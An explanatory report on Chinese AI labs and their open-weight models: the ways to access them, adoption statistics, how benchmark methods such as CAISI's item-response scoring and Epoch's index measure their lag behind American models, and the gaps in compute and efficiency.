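# Chinese frontier AI models: how likely one is to lead, and what to check before building on one

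## Chinese AI labs and the three ways to use their models

A handful of Chinese companies build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, that come close to the best American ones. The companies mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers, while the Chinese companies usually let anyone download and run theirs. They also tend to charge less for access to models on their own servers. Developers around the world now use these models, which raises the questions of whether one will soon be the best in the world and what a company should check before building a product on one.

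### Tokens, weights and training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and labs bill by the token. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $3.10 per million tokens of output (what the model writes) for M4, its newest model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

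A model calculates each prediction using numbers set during training, called its weights or parameters. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, likens the model to a brain and the weights to the values wired inside it. In practice, the weights amount to a very large file. Those of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, take up 865 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Anyone with that file and a powerful enough machine can run the model without asking DeepSeek, while everyone else has to send their text to someone who can.

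Large models often come with two parameter counts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but its design, called a mixture of experts, uses only 49 billion "active" parameters for each token. The total determines how much memory the machine needs. The active count is a rough guide to how much computing each token takes, and so to how much the model costs to run.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the lab feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3-Max model, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement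 learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the lab adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked.

Chinese labs now spend a substantial share of their budgets on post-training. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3, whose weights it had published in July 2026, far more post-training and released the result in October as K3.1 Pro. According to Kimi's announcement, the score on the company's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. An in-house test is weak evidence of a model's quality, but the release shows that a lab can launch a new flagship in three months without repeating pre-training, the most expensive step.

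Journalists and companies often call these models "open source". Luong uses a stricter definition, in which a fully open-source release includes the code, the training data and the weights. Most models that people describe as open come with only the weights, which is why they are called open-weight. A buyer can run and alter such a model but usually can't find out what it was trained on.

Luong uses "frontier" for the most capable models available at a given time, which excludes models that labs have not released. Labs finish and test models before they sell them, and the leading American companies hold stronger models than any they have released. Some Chinese labs may be starting to hold back their strongest models too. On 4 December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights. So a Chinese model that "takes first place" would be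 first among the models that outsiders can use, and outsiders mostly cannot tell who has the best unreleased model.

### The labs

China has dozens of companies with competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among three, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Six of the Chinese companies matter most here.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Few people had heard of it before early 2025, when its success knocked $1 trillion off US technology stocks. It publishes the weights of its main models on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, and releases the recent ones under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

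Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It sells access to a model before publishing the weights. In October, it added K3.1 Pro to its app and paid service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes the GLM models, and it works in much the same way. When it announced GLM-5.3, it said the weights would follow in two weeks, according to Yicai's *智谱发布GLM-5.3模型 拥有更强编程能力* (2026). The weights are now on Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3* page.

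Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family of models, which come in a wide range of sizes. In July it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and promised to release the weights soon, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2021 by former engineers from the surveillance company SenseTime. It has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. It sells its M4 model now and plans to publish the weights once internal and outside safety tests are finished, which it hopes will be within weeks.

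ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the exception because it sells access to its leading models, including the video generator Seedance, and publishes weights mainly for smaller ones. When Hollywood studios threatened legal action over Seedance earlier this year, ByteDance paused the global rollout, which it could not have done if it had already published the model's weights.

Chinese labs that give their models away can still earn money from cloud services, agent platforms and customisation, according to People's Daily. Luong adds that a popular free model also helps a young company attract talent and investors. Chinese government policy has favoured open models too, partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Luong leaves open whether the labs prefer this strategy or were forced into it because they started late and had too few chips.

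### Releases since DeepSeek-R1

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which reasons through intermediate steps before it answers.
- 6 November 2025: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, judged it the most capable Chinese model at that point.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4 in two sizes, Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Flash (284 billion), with the weights of both.
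- By mid-July 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is on the market.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters the largest open-weight model up to then.
- 12 August 2026: DeepSeek brings out an updated V4-Pro, labelled 0813, on its paid service. The weights follow, as Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, recorded.
- 14 August 2026: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, which has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2 and more post-training.
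- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash (552 billion parameters) with its weights.
- 17 October 2026: DeepSeek updates that model as V4.1 Flash-1017, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 3 December 2026: MiniMax launches M4 (2.74 trillion parameters), without weights for now.
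- 4 December 2026: TechNode reports that Alibaba has opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model.

A company that picked the best DeepSeek model in April would have had several newer ones to consider by the end of October. Whether it had to switch depended on how it accessed the model.

### Three ways in

The easiest way to use a lab's model is through the lab's own service, either a chat app or an API, which lets a company's software send text to the lab's servers and get text back. The lab runs the servers, receives every prompt and decides which model answers. About a month after updating V4-Pro, DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would send every V4-Pro request to the smaller V4.1-Flash instead, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. DeepSeek said the newer model had beaten the old one in several tests of quality, cost and speed, but it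 published no data to support this. Even if the newer model is better, the change gave customers who had tested their products on V4-Pro a different model, whether they wanted it or not.

A third-party host is a cloud company that runs a model's published weights on its own machines and sells access. Prompts go to the host, and the lab need not see them. This option isn't available for M4 because MiniMax hasn't published its weights, and TechNode lists only MiniMax's own coding product and API as ways to get the model.

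A third-party host may still be in China. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, sells access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Yicai reported in July that it had cut the price of the fast version. OpenRouter, a popular marketplace, lets developers reach many companies' models through one account, but it passes each request on to a provider that runs the model. When Willison found V4 Pro 0813 there in August, DeepSeek had not yet published the weights, so those requests presumably went to DeepSeek's own servers. A buyer who cares where the text goes has to ask which provider runs the model.

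The last way to use the models is self-hosting, where the user runs the weights on machines it owns or rents. The software looks simple to set up, since DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for V4.1-Flash gives one command to install vLLM, a free program for running models, and another to start the model. Providing the hardware is harder. The August version of V4-Pro is an 893-gigabyte download, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, so a company needs a server with many chips and people who can keep it running. The V4-Flash preview is 160 gigabytes, which makes it much easier to host.

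In exchange, the user gets control, because the lab receives no prompts and cannot swap the model. Companies that had downloaded V4-Pro before September could keep using exactly the model they had tested. However, nobody improves the model for the user. A rented machine still belongs to a cloud provider, but the user chooses the model and the software on it.

### How many people use them

Most of the impressive adoption figures come from people with a case to make. Chinese state media want to show that the world is embracing Chinese AI. Luong's commission exists to warn Congress about competition with China, and large numbers support that warning. The figures are probably sound, but people draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

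Luong reports that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives, models that developers make by modifying somebody else's, on Hugging Face. That is more than any Western family has. But the commission's tallies of derivatives include compressed copies of a model as well as versions retrained for a new purpose, so 100,000 derivatives amount to far fewer than 100,000 products. The figure also excludes models that companies keep private. For example, BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, told People's Daily that it had built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open models, and such a model need never appear on Hugging Face.

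Download counts have similar problems. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua, and China's industry ministry puts total downloads worldwide above 10 billion. But one engineer testing a setup can download the same model many times, while a company that downloads it once may serve a million customers. Small models also make up much of the total. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a specialised video-captioning model with about 7 billion parameters, which ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's. Its downloads reflect real adoption, but have little to do with the frontier. Conversely, a strong model can have few downloads. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model, had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and under 5% of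 those of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

Token counts are closer to actual use. Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, or about 17 trillion a day, and People's Daily says they had led the marketplace for 29 weeks running. The same article puts token use inside China at more than 500 trillion a day, roughly thirty times as much, so OpenRouter covers only a small part of total use. It also leaves out self-hosted models and the many businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its customers are developers who can change models easily. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June, and it was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of that month. A ranking that changes this fast is good evidence of what developers are trying out, but much weaker evidence of what large companies have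 settled on.

Luong also cites an estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of US startups build on Chinese base models. Luong calls the estimate rough, and it is one investor's impression. Examples of named customers are rarer but more reliable. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service chatbots because, according to Luong, it costs little and its abilities are comparable to those of leading American models.

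## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and how this is measured

Popularity is a poor guide to ability, so evaluators give many models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and compare the scores. Turning those scores into a measure of the gap between models is harder. Some evaluators report the gap in points on a scale, while others report a capability lag, the number of months between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model reaching it.

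Estimates of the gap vary a lot, even for a single model. In July 2026, the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six weeks behind the American frontier on one well-known index and about five months behind on another. CAISI's method is the best place to start because CAISI publishes its formula.

### From test scores to points

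A plain average of test scores counts easy and hard tests equally. CAISI (2026) avoids this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, from the record of which models got which tasks right.

Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

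p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 88% if ability is 2 above difficulty and 12% if it is 2 below.

To evaluate DeepSeek's V4-Pro, CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five subject areas (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and equal weight to each benchmark within an area. The formula uses only the difference θ − δ, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the gap between two models can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of either model's ability.

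The last step converts ability into points. If a model has probability p of solving a task, its odds of success are p / (1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. The task's difficulty cancels out when comparing two models, so a gap of G points multiplies the odds by 10^(G/400) on every task.

CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260 points and V4-Pro 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1, so V4-Pro's are about 0.28 to 1, or a 22% chance. V4-Pro would succeed about 88% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but only about 7% of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The cheaper V4-Pro might therefore seem almost as good to a buyer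 with easy tasks, but it would be close to useless for a buyer with hard ones.

CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true multiplier probably lies between about 11 and 18. The method simplifies by giving each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at code and weak at chemistry gets a score somewhere in between. It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

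To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date. It then draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines.

### What CAISI found

CAISI put V4-Pro, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, about eight months behind. Its nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, from August 2025. DeepSeek's own technical report made the model look about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's scores:

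| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
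| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| CAISI's overall points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4-Pro is close to GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and far behind on the rest. CAISI has not published the tasks in PortBench, its own benchmark. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

One explanation is contamination. Questions and answers from a public benchmark end up on the web and then in the training data, so the model recalls answers it could not have worked out. A lab can also tune a model towards public tests in post-training without copying any answers. CAISI stresses that PortBench is uncontaminated, and a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek's good public scores come partly from memorisation.

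The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has nearly the same pattern of scores as V4-Pro, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to the public test, or PortBench is harder and weaker models of any nationality do badly on it. The hacking challenges also weaken the conclusion, because they are public and V4-Pro still trails GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on them (CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score from a subset of the tasks).

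Saturation better explains most of the pattern. Once every good model scores above 90% on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Competition mathematics is the extreme case, where V4-Pro ties with GPT-5.5 and a much weaker model scores three points lower.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, which makes the lag about six months. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

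The estimated gap fell from eight months to six in a few weeks, but this may overstate how quickly Chinese models are catching up. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than V4-Pro (43.8%, with margins of about five points on each score). CAISI had also changed its benchmarks between the two assessments. The July one left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly, and dropped the abstract-reasoning category.

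CAISI's testing procedure was fair to the Chinese models. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, so its capability scores measure those models at their best, not the versions sold to customers, which refuse more requests.

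### Hacking tests

Governments care most about whether a model can break into computers. CAISI fitted a second scale to hacking tasks alone and found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. The chain would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

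AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model even when it was new, so V4-Pro probably trailed by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

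Kimi K3 was an early check on that. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole chain in one of ten attempts. Four American models had done so before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

A separate test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it comes from this one benchmark.

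Still, K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11 on the same network. The Chinese labs were improving quickly but were far behind, and a single figure for the lag cannot show both.

### What counts as catching up

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a longer record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by a method related to CAISI's, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4.

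Those figures stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch's later data, Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, nine months after o3, scores about one point higher. That difference is well inside the margin of error.

Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open model trailed closed ones by four months on average. This is close to a comparison of China with America, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed. To get the four-month figure, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and used a lenient rule, under which an open model had caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

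Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimise more for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, including ones that American labs haven't released.

Scaling01 applied the same index to Kimi K3 and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The post distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking lag, which is the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's best model. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same speed. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, scaling01 projected a forward-looking lag of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The projection assumes that past trends continue, but model releases don't follow smooth trends. The distinction is still useful because a backward-looking lag of five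 months can be good or bad news for the follower, depending on how fast the leader is improving.

### Votes and percentages

The smallest gaps come from user votes. On Arena, a public website, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a chess-like scale, where a 400-point lead again means tenfold odds of winning. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time.

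The 39-point gap on Arena and the 460-point gap from CAISI are compatible because Arena measures the odds of winning a vote, while CAISI measures the odds of solving a task. Most people ask a chatbot for things that any good model can do, then choose between two adequate answers on tone, layout and length. They also can't easily check whether a long program or a proof is correct.

Web pages are the clearest example, since voters judge them largely on looks. NDTV reported that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding ranking after its release, and scaling01 noted that it beat every American model at building web pages. In the same weeks, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Arena is a sensible guide for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot or an attractive landing page, but a poor one for work that has a right answer.

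Newspapers often report these gaps as percentages. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which said that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March. The 2.7% is the 39-point Arena lead divided by a rating of about 1,450.

The percentage gap between two ratings is meaningless because the ratings have no natural zero. V4-Pro is 37% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every score, V4-Pro would be 4% behind, but neither model's chance of solving any task would change.

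Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes the most quoted percentage for the gap. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, according to China Daily.

Neither article explains how the percentage is calculated, except that it comes from leading benchmarks. If it is an average of test scores, it depends heavily on which tests are included, as CAISI's results for V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 show. Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, V4-Pro averages 88% on the remaining six tests and GPT-5.5 averages 92%, so V4-Pro is about 4% behind. On all nine tests, the averages are 72% and 87%, so V4-Pro is 17% behind.

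The percentage gap can also shrink just because the leader has reached the top score on a test while the follower keeps improving, whether or not the follower has gained on harder work. The direction of Bloomberg's figures is probably right for the period up to September, since Epoch and AISI also found fairly short lags in 2026, but the size of the change is hard to interpret.

### Who does the measuring

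Labs choose which test results they publish, so they probably favor flattering ones. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, where it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools), and that none covered serious mathematics, long documents or safety. Moonshot's figures do support the narrower claim that K3 is near the frontier in coding.

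CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. This could bias its results in either direction, since a wide gap suggests that the restrictions work and a narrow one is an argument for tightening them. CAISI says it committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance, which stops it from picking tests after seeing the results. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, whose designers chose rewriting command-line tools as a test of programming ability. Keeping a test private prevents labs from training on it, but also prevents other researchers from checking it.

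People with different interests see the same weakness. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is outside the government, and V4-Pro trails by about as much on it as on PortBench. In an October article in China Daily, a state newspaper, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu had no reason to favor American models, and his description roughly matches CAISI's table.

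### The gap in November and December 2026

The Intelligence Index changed more than any other index during 2026. It is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. Kimi K3 had looked only six weeks behind on this index. Scaling01 criticised the index at the time because the company picks the weights by hand and ignores how hard each test is. Agents and short coding jobs then made up 58% of the total. Scaling01 thought the index measured everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That is a fair description, and for many buyers it is a reason to use the index.

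In July, K3 ranked third in the world on the index, according to Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented China as having caught up, but also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on newer systems that could restore some of the American lead. The two companies released them at the beginning of September. By 10 September, the top six models were all non-Chinese, with GLM-5.3 seventh and K3 ninth, according to 范's *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (2026).

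Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index over the same period. In September it dropped GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private tests to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 27 October it published version 5, a larger overhaul (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index, and a quarter of it is science, including research tasks that models carry out on a computer over many steps.

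On the old version, the best Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader. On the new one it was 12 points behind, scoring 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models were the same, and the gap grew because the tests were harder. Kimi scored 37% on a set of very difficult expert questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on the research tasks, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it ranked first in the world on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 67%.

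Version 5 is probably the better guide to difficult work, since it agrees with what CAISI had found using a different method. Still, a company that wanted an agent to run its servers might reasonably care more about Terminal-Bench than about scientific research tasks.

Since then the gap has widened again, and this time the widening can't be attributed to the tests. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published on 8 December by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the tenth-placed model had 51. MiniMax's M4 was 12th with 47, just ahead of K3.1 Pro.

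In about six weeks the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. Even that one point is doubtful evidence of progress, because K3.1 Pro itself went from 46 to 47 during that time and M4 only matched it, as IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported.

虎嗅网 also compares the 18-point gap with a four-point gap in January, which exaggerates the reversal because the January figure comes from the older, easier set of tests. The fall in rank from third in July to 12th in December has the same problem, and much of it happened because American companies now release several strong models each. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and pushes a Chinese rival down a place, even though it is not the company's flagship.

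The index doesn't measure the lag in months, but its scores imply a minimum. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it scored 57 on version 5. M4 came out exactly three months later and scored 47. M4 was therefore more than three months behind, and probably a good deal more, since American models must have passed 47 some time before they reached 57. The better estimates for the models of spring and summer were about four to eight months, and nothing in the December ranking suggests that the lag is now shorter. It seems likely to be towards the upper end of that range. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months, citing chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

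The gap narrowed over the summer but has since at least partly widened again. Some of the narrowing was real, because AISI measured shorter lags in 2026 than in 2025 on tests that had little to do with Arena votes or saturated science questions. The rest came from easy tests, and it disappeared when Artificial Analysis replaced them. The widening since October is also real, but it covers only six weeks, in which all three leading American labs released new models.

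Chinese labs release in bursts too. MiniMax's previous model, M3, came out in June and scores 19 on the index, while M4 scores 47. Z.ai gained ten points between GLM-5.3, released in August, and GLM-5.4, released on 2 December. MiniMax is now working on M4.1. Its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, promised that the gap would keep shrinking, but not that the new model would beat Claude Opus 5.5.

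## Compute, chips and efficiency

A lab needs computing power, or compute, to train its models, run them for customers and do experiments. In an experiment, researchers try a new method on small models, then larger ones, before risking it on a full training run. Most of the compute that AI labs pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

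The price of one training run is a poor guide to what a model cost to develop. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final run of V3, its late-2024 model, and leaves out the earlier experiments. US security agencies also allege that DeepSeek understated the cost because it had trained on American models' outputs, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

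A lab that is short of chips has to choose between earning money from its current model and training the next one. By the end of August, Z.ai's customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026). The company's cost of sales in the first half of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, mainly because it paid more for computing services.

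### How large the gap is

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Company accounts suggest that the gap grew in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

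The published results of the two Chinese companies don't include a comparable figure, but their total spending sets a rough ceiling on what they spent on compute. MiniMax had revenue of $117 million and an adjusted loss of $293 million, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026), so it spent about $410 million, including salaries and marketing. The same calculation for Z.ai gives about 2.9 billion yuan, or a little over $400 million. Anthropic's compute bill alone was about ten times what the two companies spent in total. If two-thirds of their spending went on compute, Anthropic's compute budget was about 16 times theirs.

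Looking only at MiniMax and Z.ai overstates the gap for China as a whole. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are far bigger and have their own data centres, so they can probably get much closer to American budgets.

Z.ai is constrained by compute as well as money. In July it raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), roughly ten times what it had spent in the previous six months. A month later its founder, Tang Jie, still attributed the company's technical choices to its limited compute (吕, 2026, *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*). Anthropic, meanwhile, plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

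### Inventing cheaper methods

A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute could in principle make up for it by using each chip better. Epoch AI asks whether efficiency methods help that lab much more than they help the rival. If both gain equally from a method, the gap stays tenfold.

Two of DeepSeek's inventions show what a poorer lab can do. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The model stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs, so one machine can serve more users.

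The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The lab needs to know whether an answer was better than it should have expected. An older method trains a second model to predict the expected score, and this second model can be as large as the first. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group:

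advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets two answers right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The lab can calculate these values without training a second model.

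Some people argue that scarce compute led to this kind of work. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude because they couldn't simply add more compute. The saving comes from comparing each token with only the most relevant earlier ones. In a text of 100,000 tokens, full attention makes about 5 billion comparisons each time it runs. Limiting each token to at most 2,000 comparisons reduces that to about 200 million. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses attention methods of this kind, and the company says the model costs about a tenth as much as GLM-5.2.

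Epoch AI accepts that a lab short of compute has more reason to gamble on a radical design that might save a lot of it, while a lab with enormous training runs loses more if a gamble fails. But the richer lab can test many more ideas, and some inventions save more at larger scale, as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) did. Richer labs can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google came up with most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Epoch concludes that richer labs probably have the advantage in invention, if either side does.

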